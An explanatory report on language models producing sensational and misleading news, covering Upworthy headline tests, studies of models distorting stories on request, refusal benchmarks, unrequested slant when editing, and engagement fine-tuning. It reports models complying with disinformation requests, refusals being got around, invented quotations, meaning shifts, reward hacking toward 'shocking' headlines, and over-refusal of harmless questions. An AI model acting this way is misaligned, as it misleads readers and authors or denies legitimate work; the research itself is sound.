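# Language models as producers of sensational and misleading text: engagement, cost, scale and countermeasures

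## Engagement, misleading news and language models

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes in reply to an instruction. It can summarize or translate a news report. It can also rewrite the report with a lurid headline and without the inconvenient facts, within seconds and for very little money. Such text is useful to content farms, which are sites or networks that publish large volumes of cheap text to earn advertising money, and to influence operations, which are covert or deceptive campaigns to sway the opinions of a target audience. Content farms, influence operations and sensational headlines all existed before language models.

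### How attention becomes money or influence

Many news sites are free to read and sell advertising space beside the text. Advertisers pay when their advertisement loads on a page or when a reader clicks on it. A story that nobody opens therefore earns nothing, however good it is. Publishers track engagement, meaning measured audience response such as clicks, likes, shares and reading time. The simplest measure is the click-through rate, which is the number of clicks on a headline or link divided by its impressions (the number of times it was shown to a reader).

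When people bought a whole newspaper, one dull story did little harm. In *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) point out that each online article has to win its own readers, who can go to any other outlet instead. These articles compete for little reading time. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, cite an estimate that most users spend less than five minutes a month on the top 25 news sites combined.

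The organisers of an influence operation can afford to lose money. They want to change opinions or votes, and they value clicks only as a way of reaching people. A content farm earns money even from a reader who opens its story, disbelieves it and leaves, whereas an influence operation has failed if its reader does the same.

Either operator gains from publishing another article as long as the return exceeds the marginal cost, the cost of producing that one extra article. A single article may bring in very little, so the marginal cost matters a great deal. It depends partly on the usable share, the proportion of a model's outputs that an operator can publish after at most light editing. If somebody has to read and repair most of the outputs, the marginal cost can be high even when generating the text costs almost nothing.

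### Sensational, misleading and false text

Suppose a town council votes to close its public swimming pool for six weeks from 1 June to replace a worn-out filter. The work has been in the budget for two years. In March a routine test found too little chlorine in the water, but staff corrected it the same afternoon and nobody fell ill. Here are three ways to distort this story.

| Version | Text | What a reader comes away believing |
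|---|---|---|
| Sensational | "Summer shock! Council SLAMS the gates on beloved pool for six weeks" | The right event, with far more alarm than it deserves |
| Misleading | "The town pool had too little chlorine in March. Now the council is closing it." | The water is unsafe, and that is why the pool is closing |
| False | "Council closes pool after dirty water puts twelve children in hospital" | Something that never happened |

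The misleading version is the calmest of the three, and every sentence in it is true. The writer has put two facts side by side and left out the filter, so readers infer a cause that does not exist. Misleading content leaves a false impression, whether or not any sentence in it is false. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive. The hospital story is disinformation when it comes from a person who invented it, but a worried neighbour who passes it on is making an honest mistake.

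Manipulative text gets readers to click on, share or believe it by giving them a distorted picture through its wording or choice of facts. Clickbait is a headline that exaggerates or withholds information to draw clicks to a story that is less interesting than the headline suggests. An example is "The real reason your pool is closing" above a four-paragraph story about a filter.

A headline can also attract more readers by being more useful. "Town pool shuts on 1 June: four places to swim instead" would probably draw more readers than "Council approves filtration works", and it leaves them better informed. But click-through rates alone don't show whether a headline is useful or manipulative.

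### Upworthy and the A/B test

Publishers measure clicks because people are bad at guessing which headlines will attract them. In *LOLA*, Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024) asked people to pick the catchier headline from pairs whose click-through rates differed significantly. Participants' answers were not significantly better than chance.

An A/B test shows versions of the same item to randomly chosen groups and compares their responses. Because chance alone decides who sees which headline, the groups are otherwise the same on average, and a large enough gap in clicks can be attributed to the wording. According to *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026), the design of a test on people ensures that it is correct, but a test that uses a language model's answers to simulate readers is correct only if its assumptions hold.

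The largest public collection of such tests comes from Upworthy, an American publisher that began in 2012 and became famous for the headlines it put on material repackaged from around the web. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released the company's records for January 2013 to April 2015 in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. The records cover 32,487 tests, with 538,272,878 impressions and 8,182,674 clicks, a click-through rate of 1.52%. Each test compared several "packages" of headline and image. Editors watched the results on a dashboard, decided when to stop the test, and usually put the winner on the whole site. Some tests varied only the image. After removing these, Ye and colleagues counted 17,681 headline tests.

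One test compared three headlines for the same story about gas drilling in New York. "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" drew 15 clicks from 2,675 impressions, or 0.56%. A headline about keeping the state "Un-Fracked In Under 5 Minutes" reached 0.72%. The headline with the most extravagant claim presented Yoko Ono as the only thing standing between New York and catastrophe. It reached 1.24%, more than twice the click rate of the plainest headline.

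Other publishers copied the style. In March 2015 an Upworthy co-founder apologised for having "kind of" broken the internet, and in 2016 Facebook changed its ranking system to show users fewer such headlines. Headline testing continued, including at respected newspapers. Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024), in *Reading dies in complexity*, obtained the records of 8,972 headline experiments that *The Washington Post* ran between March 2021 and December 2022. The newspaper's software stopped a test once one headline led with 95% confidence. If no headline had reached that threshold after 20 minutes, the software chose whichever was ahead.

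*Author Correction* (2024) reports that 7,004 tests in the Upworthy archive, 22% of the total, probably did not assign readers at random. All of them ran between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014, when a server that stored copies of pages seems to have sent everyone the same version for a time before moving on to the next. The archive's creators alerted seven groups of scientists who had published causal findings from the data. The groups repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and no finding changed materially (Matias, 2024).

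### What human-written headlines reveal about the incentive

The best-known of those findings comes from Robertson and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They used a standard dictionary to count the positive and negative words in 53,699 headlines from 12,448 Upworthy tests, and compared each headline only with others for the same story. For a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, while each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

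These percentages are relative, which news reports of the study can easily obscure. The average click-through rate in the sample was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or some 32 extra clicks per 100,000 impressions. A publisher with a huge audience would want those clicks, but negative wording accounts for only a small part of the difference between winning and losing headlines, as the Yoko Ono example suggests. Gligorić and colleagues, working with 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines, also found that negative words were associated with winning. Yet their model, which used eleven features of wording including pronouns and length, picked the winner only 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

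The result for positive words is less certain. Gligorić and colleagues found no significant effect. Counting words from a dictionary is also imprecise, because it ignores context. "Pretty" was among the most common positive words in the sample of Robertson and colleagues, and it counts as positive even in "pretty awful". Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, first reproduced both original results, then had two language models judge the meaning of each headline instead of counting words. With this method, they still found the effect of negativity but no longer found the effect of positivity.

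In the study by Robertson and colleagues, words of sadness raised clicks slightly, words of fear lowered them, and words of anger had no clear effect. The target of the negativity may matter more than the emotion. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Upworthy headlines mentioning social groups, negativity about a group the reader does not belong to raised engagement by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negativity about the reader's own group. This difference is more useful to someone willing to slant a story than the average effect of negative words.

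Withholding information also attracts clicks, up to a point. In *When curiosity gaps backfire*, Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) describe an early Upworthy success, a video that drew 17 million views after its caption was changed from "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is ...". They scored headlines in 8,977 tests by how concrete their words were. More concrete headlines got fewer clicks in about half of the tests, where the headlines were already fairly specific, but more clicks in the vaguest 8.7%, apparently because readers want a rough idea of what is being withheld.

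Some ways of attracting clicks are harmless. Shulman and colleagues found that simpler headlines, with more common words and more readable phrasing, drew slightly more clicks at both *The Washington Post* and Upworthy. An editor can simplify a headline in this way without changing the facts.

The Upworthy findings may not hold elsewhere, because Upworthy's readers had chosen a site known for clickbait. The broadest evidence comes from *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, which covers more than 150,000 headline tests on 398 news platforms. It reports no average effect of negative wording, but large differences between platforms. Accompanying experiments with 8,369 people suggest a reason. Readers looking for credible information took negative language as a sign that someone was trying to manipulate them and engaged less, while for readers looking for enjoyment, the same language could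 add to the appeal.

Engagement includes sharing as well as clicking. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) examined 95,282 articles from four American and British news sites and found that users were 1.91 times more likely to share links to the negative ones. The study was observational, so the negative stories may have differed in other ways, such as importance. Robertson and colleagues suggest that people have different motives for sharing than for clicking, because others can see what they share.

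Publishers therefore have an incentive to run whatever their own audience will click on, which is not always bad news. They can learn this through testing, and on some sites it will be gloom, contempt for outsiders or headlines that withhold a fact. People wrote and tested all the Upworthy headlines, years before chatbots could generate them. Upworthy's editors commonly had to write 25 headlines for a single story, and a language model removes that labour.

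### How a language model produces text, and who controls it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The user supplies a prompt containing an instruction and perhaps an article to rewrite or a few examples to imitate. From the prompt, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because of this random draw, one prompt can yield many different headlines for the same story. A setting called temperature controls how often the model draws an unlikely token, and at zero it always takes the most likely one. Nothing in the procedure itself checks whether a sentence is true, so instructions to be accurate and instructions to alarm the reader both work by shifting the probabilities. Developers can build finer controls.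 *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) presents a system with one setting for engagement and another for restraint. Without restraint, its sample headlines relied on exaggeration and emotional triggers. Turning restraint on made the language more sober and informative while keeping the chosen engagement tactic.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples. Unlike prompting, it changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities. After training on enough examples of one style, the model writes in that style without instructions. Fine-tuning need not be expensive. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Upworthy's results to predict winning headlines. They used a common shortcut that trains a small set of added numbers instead of changing the original weights, which makes fine-tuning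 feasible on modest hardware.

Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons between two outputs for the same prompt, making the preferred output more likely. In a common version, developers first fit a scoring program to many such comparisons. If it gives two texts the scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*))), so equal scores mean even odds and a lead of 2 means about 88%. The developers then train the language model to write texts that score highly. Companies use this method to make models helpful and to teach them to refuse harmful requests. Developers can also use clicks as the preferences. This would be engagement optimisation, which means choosing or training text to raise measured engagement, regardless of its other effects. The danger is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure by a shortcut that defeats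 its purpose. For example, a headline can win clicks by promising something the article lacks, because readers click before they find out.

Where a model runs also affects what a company can do to prevent misuse and trace generated text. Many people use models through a company's website or programming interface, and the company keeps the weights on its own machines. It can train the model to refuse requests, check its records for abuse and close accounts. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model this way, but the customer has to hand over the training data and never sees the weights. An open-weight model can be downloaded and run by anyone on their own machines. The user can fine-tune it freely, including to weaken its refusals, and no company sees the prompts or the results. A company can add a watermark, a statistical pattern in generated text that software can recognise later, but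 someone running their own copy can leave it out. Others must then rely on a detector, a program that estimates whether a text is machine-written or, separately, whether it is misleading, or on provenance, meaning recorded or verifiable information about where a text came from and how it was made.

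## Laboratory tests of models told to distort a factual story

The most direct way to study how a language model distorts a factual story is to instruct it to do so. Researchers choose the story and the instruction, then compare the output with the original to see how readily the model complies and how many of the facts remain.

### Six ways to change a true story

An invented news item contains five facts about a town library. The library will close on Mondays from 1 September. It will stay open later on Thursdays, which keeps its week at 40 hours. No jobs will be lost. The council approved the plan by 7 votes to 2. The head librarian retires in August after 30 years. Each version below moves a little further from these facts.

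| Change | Rewritten text | Facts that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Book lovers face bolted doors every Monday from 1 September. The library will cling to its 40 hours a week by opening later on Thursdays. No jobs will go. The council waved the plan through by 7 votes to 2, and the head librarian bows out in August after 30 years." | All five |
| Emphasis | "Two councillors voted against bolting the library's doors on Mondays, but seven colleagues outvoted them. The closures start on 1 September. The head librarian bows out in August after 30 years. No jobs will go, and later opening on Thursdays keeps the week at 40 hours." | All five, with the reassuring ones last |
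| Omission | "Two councillors voted against bolting the library's doors on Mondays, but seven colleagues outvoted them. The closures start on 1 September. The head librarian bows out in August after 30 years." | The Monday closure, the vote and the retirement |
| False implication | "In August the head librarian leaves after 30 years. In September the library starts bolting its doors on Mondays." | The Monday closure and the retirement |
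| Altered detail | "In August the head librarian leaves after 30 years. In September the library starts bolting its doors from Monday to Wednesday." | The retirement |
| Invented event | "Head librarian storms out as council sells library to bowling alley" | None |

The fifth version is the first to contain a false statement. The fourth misleads without one, as the misleading version of the swimming-pool story does, by suggesting that the library is in decline and that its head is leaving because of it.

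Researchers have studied several of these changes separately. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) uses models to rewrite articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone, with instructions to keep every fact. News outlets also vary their tone and emphasis. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) grades 63,926 headlines from three Chinese outlets on a five-level scale, from objective description to several kinds of manipulation at once. The top two levels accounted for 6.8% of headlines at Xinhua, the state news agency, and 17.2% at the regional site Jingchu Net.

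*What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) examines omission in the previews that readers see before they open an article. Missing background was by far the most common reason that a preview misled. Restoring that background, which would take one sentence about Thursdays in the library story, was often enough to prevent the wrong inference.

*When Agents Persuade* (2026) counts six rhetorical techniques in articles by people and by three models. In the propaganda they were asked to write, all three models used loaded language and exaggeration more often than human propagandists did. When asked for ordinary articles, the models used most of the six techniques less often than people did, so the sensational style came largely from the instruction.

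### Early experiments with GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT

*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, shows that research on misuse grew rapidly after 2023. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Lucas, Uchendu and colleagues, 2023) was among the first studies to test distortion systematically. The researchers gave verified news reports and social media posts to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and asked for false versions at three levels of distortion: minor (not noticeable at once), major (noticeable) and critical (conspicuous).

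One source text compared deaths from drug overdoses with deaths from COVID-19. The minor version changed "twice as many" to "FIVE" times and referred to a crime against humanity. The major version swapped the two causes of death and accused politicians of negligence. The critical version replaced the figure with a vague "MORE" and described a disaster that was "wiping out our city". The grades describe how visible a change is, not how much harm it does. A false "five times as many" counts as minor, although it is the sort of figure that people remember and repeat.

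GPT-3.5 refused plain requests for disinformation, but the researchers got around its refusals. They also asked it for accurate paraphrases, for comparison. Automatic checks then looked for outputs that had failed at their task. The researchers reported a failure rate of 38%, though their counts before and after filtering give 36% of 43,272 texts. One check, which compared each text's facts with those of the original, removed 3,281 supposed fakes for staying too close to the original facts and 8,707 paraphrases for straying too far from them. GPT-3.5 was therefore unreliable at both distorting and paraphrasing, at least as measured by an automatic score with a cut-off that the researchers chose.

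Lucas and colleagues wrote the instructions themselves, whereas Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a contest to see what other people would do. The contest, described in *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?*, ran for four weeks at Pennsylvania State University in spring 2024. The 110 participating students and staff used tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to produce 252 fake stories. They had to explain how they had made each story and why it was demonstrably false.

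Participants gave the model true facts to distort in only 11.5% of cases. In 46.0% they supplied a false statement for it to expand into an article, in 26.6% they gave only an instruction about topic or style, and in 17.1% they supplied an article or other examples to imitate. They then added invented quotations or citations to 20.2% of the stories, asked for successive improvements to 22.2% and revised 9.1% by hand.

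Starting from true facts did not obviously make a story more convincing. A separate group of participants recognised 71% of the stories that distorted supplied facts and 66% of those that expanded a false statement, though these figures come from a small number of stories. The contest is also weak evidence about professionals, because its entrants were volunteers competing for prizes of up to $500. A content farm with a daily quota would probably put less effort into each story.

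### An election campaign in the laboratory

Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues measured how often models refuse, which neither of these experiments did, in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (*PLOS One*, 2025). They divided an imaginary British campaign into four stages: a news article with a false claim, a profile for a fake social media account, a post reacting to the article, and a reply agreeing with the post. Half of the 2,200 requests concerned voting, such as a changed polling date in a named town, and the rest concerned invented stories about 50 real members of parliament.

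The researchers sent these requests, undisguised, to 13 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 3 (April 2024). Another model sorted the answers into compliance, open refusal, evasion and incoherent text. Only three models (Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro) openly refused more than 10% of requests in either half. Across all 13, the refusal rate was 6.8% for the voting claims and 12.4% for the stories about politicians.

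The three models that refused most often did so inconsistently. They were more likely to refuse when asked to write in a right-wing voice than in a left-wing one. They were also more likely to refuse when the text targeted women rather than men, or Labour politicians rather than Conservatives. Llama 2 and Gemma also refused to answer harmless questions about elections.

Many of the requests in this study looked innocuous, which makes the low refusal rates less alarming. One request, for the profile of a left-wing resident of a town, contains no falsehood, and one of the invented stories is about a politician approving a nuclear power station. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that much of the material appears harmless out of context. A model that sees one such request at a time has little reason to refuse it, which helps anyone who splits a campaign into small tasks.

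In the second half of the study, 2,340 people in Britain tried to tell the models' texts from human ones. At each stage, a participant saw 15 items by one model and 15 by people, in random order. The researchers defined a model's "humanness" as the share of its items that participants labelled human, which exceeded 50% for nine of the 13 models. Llama 3 reached 62% and Gemini 59%, and two models scored higher on average than the human writers.

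The models did worse with local material. Average humanness was 53% for a story about a politician in a left-wing voice, 48% for the same story in a right-wing voice and 44% for a changed election date in London. Some of the low scores are due to refusals, which were included among the items and which participants easily recognised as machine-written. Participants judged who had written each item and did not have to consider whether it was true, so a high score does not mean that people would believe the text.

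### What models of 2026 refuse

Models from 2026 also differ widely in what they refuse. The broadest comparison is *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), a test that changes every week. Its software collects about a million items a week from media and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. It extracts claims that would do harm if people believed them and discards those that a fact-check finds true. The researchers then ask each model to write social media posts promoting a sample of 50 remaining claims. The requests use four wordings and never mention where a claim came from or whether it is true.

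A judging model decides whether the post makes the claim stronger, for example by adding an invented source or consequence, leaves it unchanged, or leaves out most of its harmful content. Quelle and colleagues count stronger and unchanged claims as compliance. The judge agreed with human reviewers about compliance 92.3% of the time. In July 2026, Quelle and colleagues reported results for 17 models, including these seven.

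| Model | Wrote a post | Claim stronger | Claim unchanged | Claim weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 19.1% | 1.1% | 7.9% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 55.8% | 0.5% | 12.8% | 20.0% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 52.8% | 0.7% | 24.5% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 100.0% | 0.0% | 44.5% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 82.7% | 1.5% | 62.3% | 11.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 85.0% | 15.8% | 50.7% | 15.6% |
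| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 99.9% | 62.2% | 28.5% | 6.9% |

Compliance ranged from 9.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 90.7% for Ministral 14B. The company that trained the model matters more than the model's size, since Mistral's 3B model complied almost as often as its 14B one.

The columns also show why counting refusals is not enough. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time and never strengthened a claim, but it weakened more than a third of them, so an operator who wanted the original accusation would have to check that each post still contained it. Ministral 14B made most claims worse than the state media had. In an earlier run, a sister model was asked only to retell a claim but turned it into a story about weaponised pathogens, which the source never mentioned.

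A model can also score well by avoiding politics, so Quelle and colleagues asked for posts about 50 plain facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with only 70% of these, partly because the judge counted its unrequested advice on journalistic ethics as weakening the claim. The three GPT-5.6 models complied with 95% to 97%. Another 50 claims were factual but critical of China. On these, compliance fell from 96% to 18% for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 88% to 24% for Kimi K3, so some of the two models' apparent safety is political censorship.

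The models rank differently on health claims. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, 2026) tested six public chatbots in late November 2025 by asking them to promote well-known falsehoods, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produced no disinformation in response to 30 direct requests, while Copilot and Meta AI produced it 47% of the time and Grok 63%. When the requests were indirect, ChatGPT and Claude still produced none, but Gemini produced it more than 90% of the time.

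ChatGPT and Gemini had improved since a similar test in 2023, when both failed on direct requests. Copilot, which rejected every direct request in 2023, had become worse. Copilot and ChatGPT ran closely related OpenAI models (GPT-5 and GPT-5.1), which suggests that the safeguards around a model can matter as much as the model itself. A result for a chatbot may therefore not hold for the same company's programming interface, which a content farm's software developers would use.

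Results depend heavily on the kind of falsehood and on what counts as a refusal. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), ten models had to write posts supporting fabricated claims on a simulated social network. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 of 540 times (2.4%), Claude Opus 5 refused three times, and the other eight models never refused. In *InfoOps Bench*, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 5 passed on harmful state-media claims only 10% of the time. The simulation counted only explicit refusals, and its claims were made up, so the models could not recognise them as familiar propaganda. In *Beyond Spam Bots*, a report from NATO's centre for strategic communications (StratCom COE), vulnerability scores for eight models ranged from 5.75% to 80%.

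Almost all of these tests use false or doubtful claims, the last two rows of the library table. Researchers have studied omission and false implication much less, and models may produce them more readily. The best evidence comes from science, where *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) reports that refusal rates were 7 percentage points lower for requests whose output could be factually correct but misleading through omission.

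The same study suggests that models often recognise a dishonest request and carry it out anyway. When the researchers rephrased requests to do something as questions about whether doing it was acceptable, the refusal rate across eight models rose from 52% to 88%. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on news, where a slanted selection of true facts is also harder to tell from ordinary editing.

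### Changes that nobody requested

Another problem, seen in GPT-3.5's failed paraphrases in 2023, is that a model may alter a story even when told to preserve its meaning. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany, investigated this in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They tested eight open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on posts and arguments that people had written about 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear power. They asked the models to improve a post or turn an argument into one, and explicitly told them to preserve the author's voice and meaning.

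The researchers trained five classifiers for each topic to score every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by its similarity to human-written texts with known positions. If a post scored 0.6 before editing and 0.7 afterwards, the model had shifted it by 0.1. The main analysis leaves out posts that changed sides, because the researchers reasoned that an author would notice and reject those edits. It therefore measures changes in how strongly a post supports its original position.

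The models shifted posts in consistent directions. Gemma 3, a Google model, moved edited posts in favour of every topic except atheism. The topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so a preference for one party doesn't fully explain the shift. Part of the reason may be that the model makes lukewarm statements sound enthusiastic, which would count as a change of tone in the library example. Other models shifted posts in broadly similar ways, although a few combinations of model and topic showed no significant shift. A model's stated opinion on a topic correlated only moderately (0.41) with the direction of the shift.

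Small shifts could add up if many people used the same tool. Tsirtsis and colleagues explore this with a mathematical model in which people repeatedly adjust their opinions after reading one another's edited posts. Let λ be the weight that people keep on their original opinion, and *m* the share of an opinion that survives editing. If everyone uses the tool, everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, the final shift in average opinion equals the one-off shift from editing multiplied by

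(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)).

With λ = 0.3 and *m* = 0.8, the multiplier is about 1.6. Further simulations used the real connections between about 80,000 Twitter users, but with simulated opinions. When 60% of the simulated users used the tool, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift.

An instruction can also introduce a slant it doesn't specify. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested a feature on X (formerly Twitter) that uses the model Grok to explain posts, running it on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok's explanations echoed the anti-abortion posts considerably more often. The researchers then removed the platform's four guidelines for the feature one at a time. Without the guideline to challenge mainstream narratives, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

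Other studies of rewriting also find that models change more than users ask for, but they disagree about how deep the changes go. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models significantly altered the meaning of essays even when told to correct only the grammar. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) tested three leading models, including GPT-5.4, on 300 personal stories. The rewritten stories contained fewer words that link causes to effects and more abstract language. Telling the models to preserve the author's voice weakened these changes but did not reverse them.

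By contrast, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 880,000 texts, concludes that models keep the core content of writing when they polish it but make its style more uniform. The findings are compatible if "core content" means the topic and the main point, since an edited post can still support gun control but do so more firmly than its author did. Similarly, an editor who uses a model to tidy up a cautious news story may publish a more confident one without intending to mislead anybody.

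### From an output to an audience

None of these experiments tested the texts on readers in ordinary life. Quelle and colleagues state that their benchmark measures how readily a model can be used in a campaign, and that measuring effects on beliefs would need a different approach. Refusal rates are also a limited guide to what operators can obtain, because an operator needs only one model that complies, and open-weight models such as Ministral remain available even when Claude or ChatGPT refuses.

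A real operator would also have to find an audience, whereas participants in the study by Williams and colleagues read the fake posts because researchers put them on the screen. Outside the laboratory, someone has to decide that the text is worth publishing, and it then competes for attention with everything else online. A model's compliance doesn't show whether anyone would see the text, let alone believe it.

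## Experiments in which models are only asked to win engagement

Editors are more likely to ask a language model for a livelier story than for a false one. If models tend to make a text more slanted or less accurate when they make it livelier, an honest publisher could get the same distortions that researchers in other experiments explicitly requested. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some prompt a model to make a text more engaging. Others train a model on texts that won more clicks, likes or votes, then check what else has changed in its writing. In several of these studies, another language model scored how engaging each text was or played the part of the audience, so the results don't include clicks from real readers.

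### Rewriting *The New York Times*

The simplest test uses a prompt. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) started with 13,508 widely shared articles that *The New York Times* published between January 2019 and May 2021. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each article from 1 to 10 for engagement (how well it attracts and holds attention) and for polarisation (how politically divisive it is). The newspaper's articles range from neutral to left-leaning, so the polarisation score mostly reflects how far an article leans left. People also rated about 1,000 of the articles, and their ratings correlated fairly well with the model's, at 0.65 for engagement and 0.72 for polarisation.

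The more engaging articles were already more polarising before any rewriting. Among articles on similar topics, each extra point of engagement was associated with about 1.07 extra points of polarisation. The researchers then asked GPT-4o mini to write a more engaging and a less engaging version of every article.

| Version | Mean engagement | Mean polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.68 | 5.53 |
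| More engaging | 8.99 | 5.89 |
| Less engaging | 3.10 | 3.09 |

Asking for livelier text raised polarisation by 0.36 points. With so many articles, this increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the standard deviation of 2.37 between articles' scores. Asking for duller text lowered polarisation by much more, partly because engagement had more room to fall than to rise.

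The same model wrote the new versions and scored them, and models tend to favour their own writing. Cheng and colleagues report that the articles that gained most in engagement also gained most in polarisation, by about 0.56 points for each point of engagement. This finding is harder to interpret because almost every livelier version scored 9 for engagement, so the largest gains belong to the articles that were dullest to begin with. Those articles were also the least polarising on average, so they had the most room to become more polarising.

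### Training on engagement alone

A publisher with its own data can go beyond prompting and fine-tune a model. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. They first trained it to imitate the livelier versions, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate scoring program. Each training example contained an original article, a more engaging version (the winner) and a less engaging one (the loser).

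DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of itself, called the reference model. If the model in training gives a text *y* the probability π(*y*) and the reference model gives it π₀(*y*), the text has an implied score of

*r*(*y*) = β log( π(*y*) / π₀(*y*) ).

The loss, the number that training reduces, is −log σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)). Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), the same formula that turns a lead in scores into a predicted chance of being preferred. The model reduces the loss by making winners more probable than the reference model does, and losers less probable. A smaller value of the setting β lets the model move further from the reference model.

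The researchers tested the trained model on 983 articles it had not seen. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored the versions of each article side by side. The model's versions scored 2.57 points higher than the originals for engagement and 1.75 points higher for polarisation. Scores from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from people supported the same conclusions.

One test article from the coronavirus pandemic reported that the White House was testing the president's circle often while the doctor for Congress could not test all 100 senators. The trained model described this as a "startling revelation" and a "chilling message". It also put quotation marks around the newspaper's paraphrase of a remark by the historian Robert Dallek, attributing to him words he may never have used.

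Cheng and colleagues checked 983 generated articles by hand and found signs of invented or unfaithful content in 3% of them. They conclude that this is not a significant problem in their setting. It might be one for a newspaper that published 100 such articles a day, since about three of them would be faulty.

Conversely, training a model to slant the news can make its writing more engaging. In another experiment, the researchers used different outlets' coverage of the same events to train Llama to turn neutral news reports into left-leaning ones. Left-leaning slant rose by 1.29, and Gemini's engagement scores rose by 1.50 points, even though the researchers did not train for engagement.

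### How reward hacking works

Training on engagement can also fail in a cruder way. In *Clickbait?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a small model to write sensational headlines in Chinese. They had no ready-made measure of sensationalism, so they trained a scoring program to distinguish headlines that had drawn many comments on Tencent News, a large Chinese news site, from plain headlines written by a summarisation program. On a test of 100 headlines, the scoring program agreed with human judges 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

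A model trained to maximise this score wrote a headline that translates as "Ten design principles for wearable devices, this message message pity introduction". The headline made no sense, but the scoring program gave it 0.99996 out of 1 because it had whatever features the program had learned to associate with sensationalism.

To prevent this, Xu and colleagues trained the model mostly to imitate the human headline when that headline was already sensational, and mostly to raise the score when it was not. The combined loss was α times the imitation loss plus (1 − α) times the loss for raising the score, where α is the human headline's score. People judged 60.8% of the resulting headlines to be sensational.

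Newer models hack their rewards in fluent English, which is harder to notice. *Why it Works* (Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, 2026) aims to improve on standard fine-tuning for marketing text. The project uses headline tests from the Upworthy archive, with the text of the articles added. *From What Works to Why It Works*, an abstract of the work covering 23,437 tested headlines, reports that standard fine-tuning on the results raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) reports that clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common. The model also overused five words and stopped using many rarer ones.

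No reader of Upworthy ever asked for this, and the steps that probably led to it are individually reasonable.

1. In each Upworthy test, the headline with the higher click-through rate becomes the winner of a training pair. A click from a disappointed reader counts as much as one from a satisfied reader.
2. Some winners are partly lucky. Sudhir gives the example of two headlines about the death penalty, one with 19 clicks from 3,017 impressions and the other with 26 from 2,974. He attributes the 38% difference in click-through rate to framing, but a gap of seven clicks could easily arise by chance.
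3. Training strengthens whatever winners have in common. The detail that makes one story interesting is of no use in the next, whereas "shocking" fits almost any story. If the word is slightly more common among winners, thousands of pairs push its probability in the same direction.
4. The data contain no signal to stop. Readers in the original tests met the word only now and then, and Upworthy never tested a website on which almost half of the headlines were "shocking".

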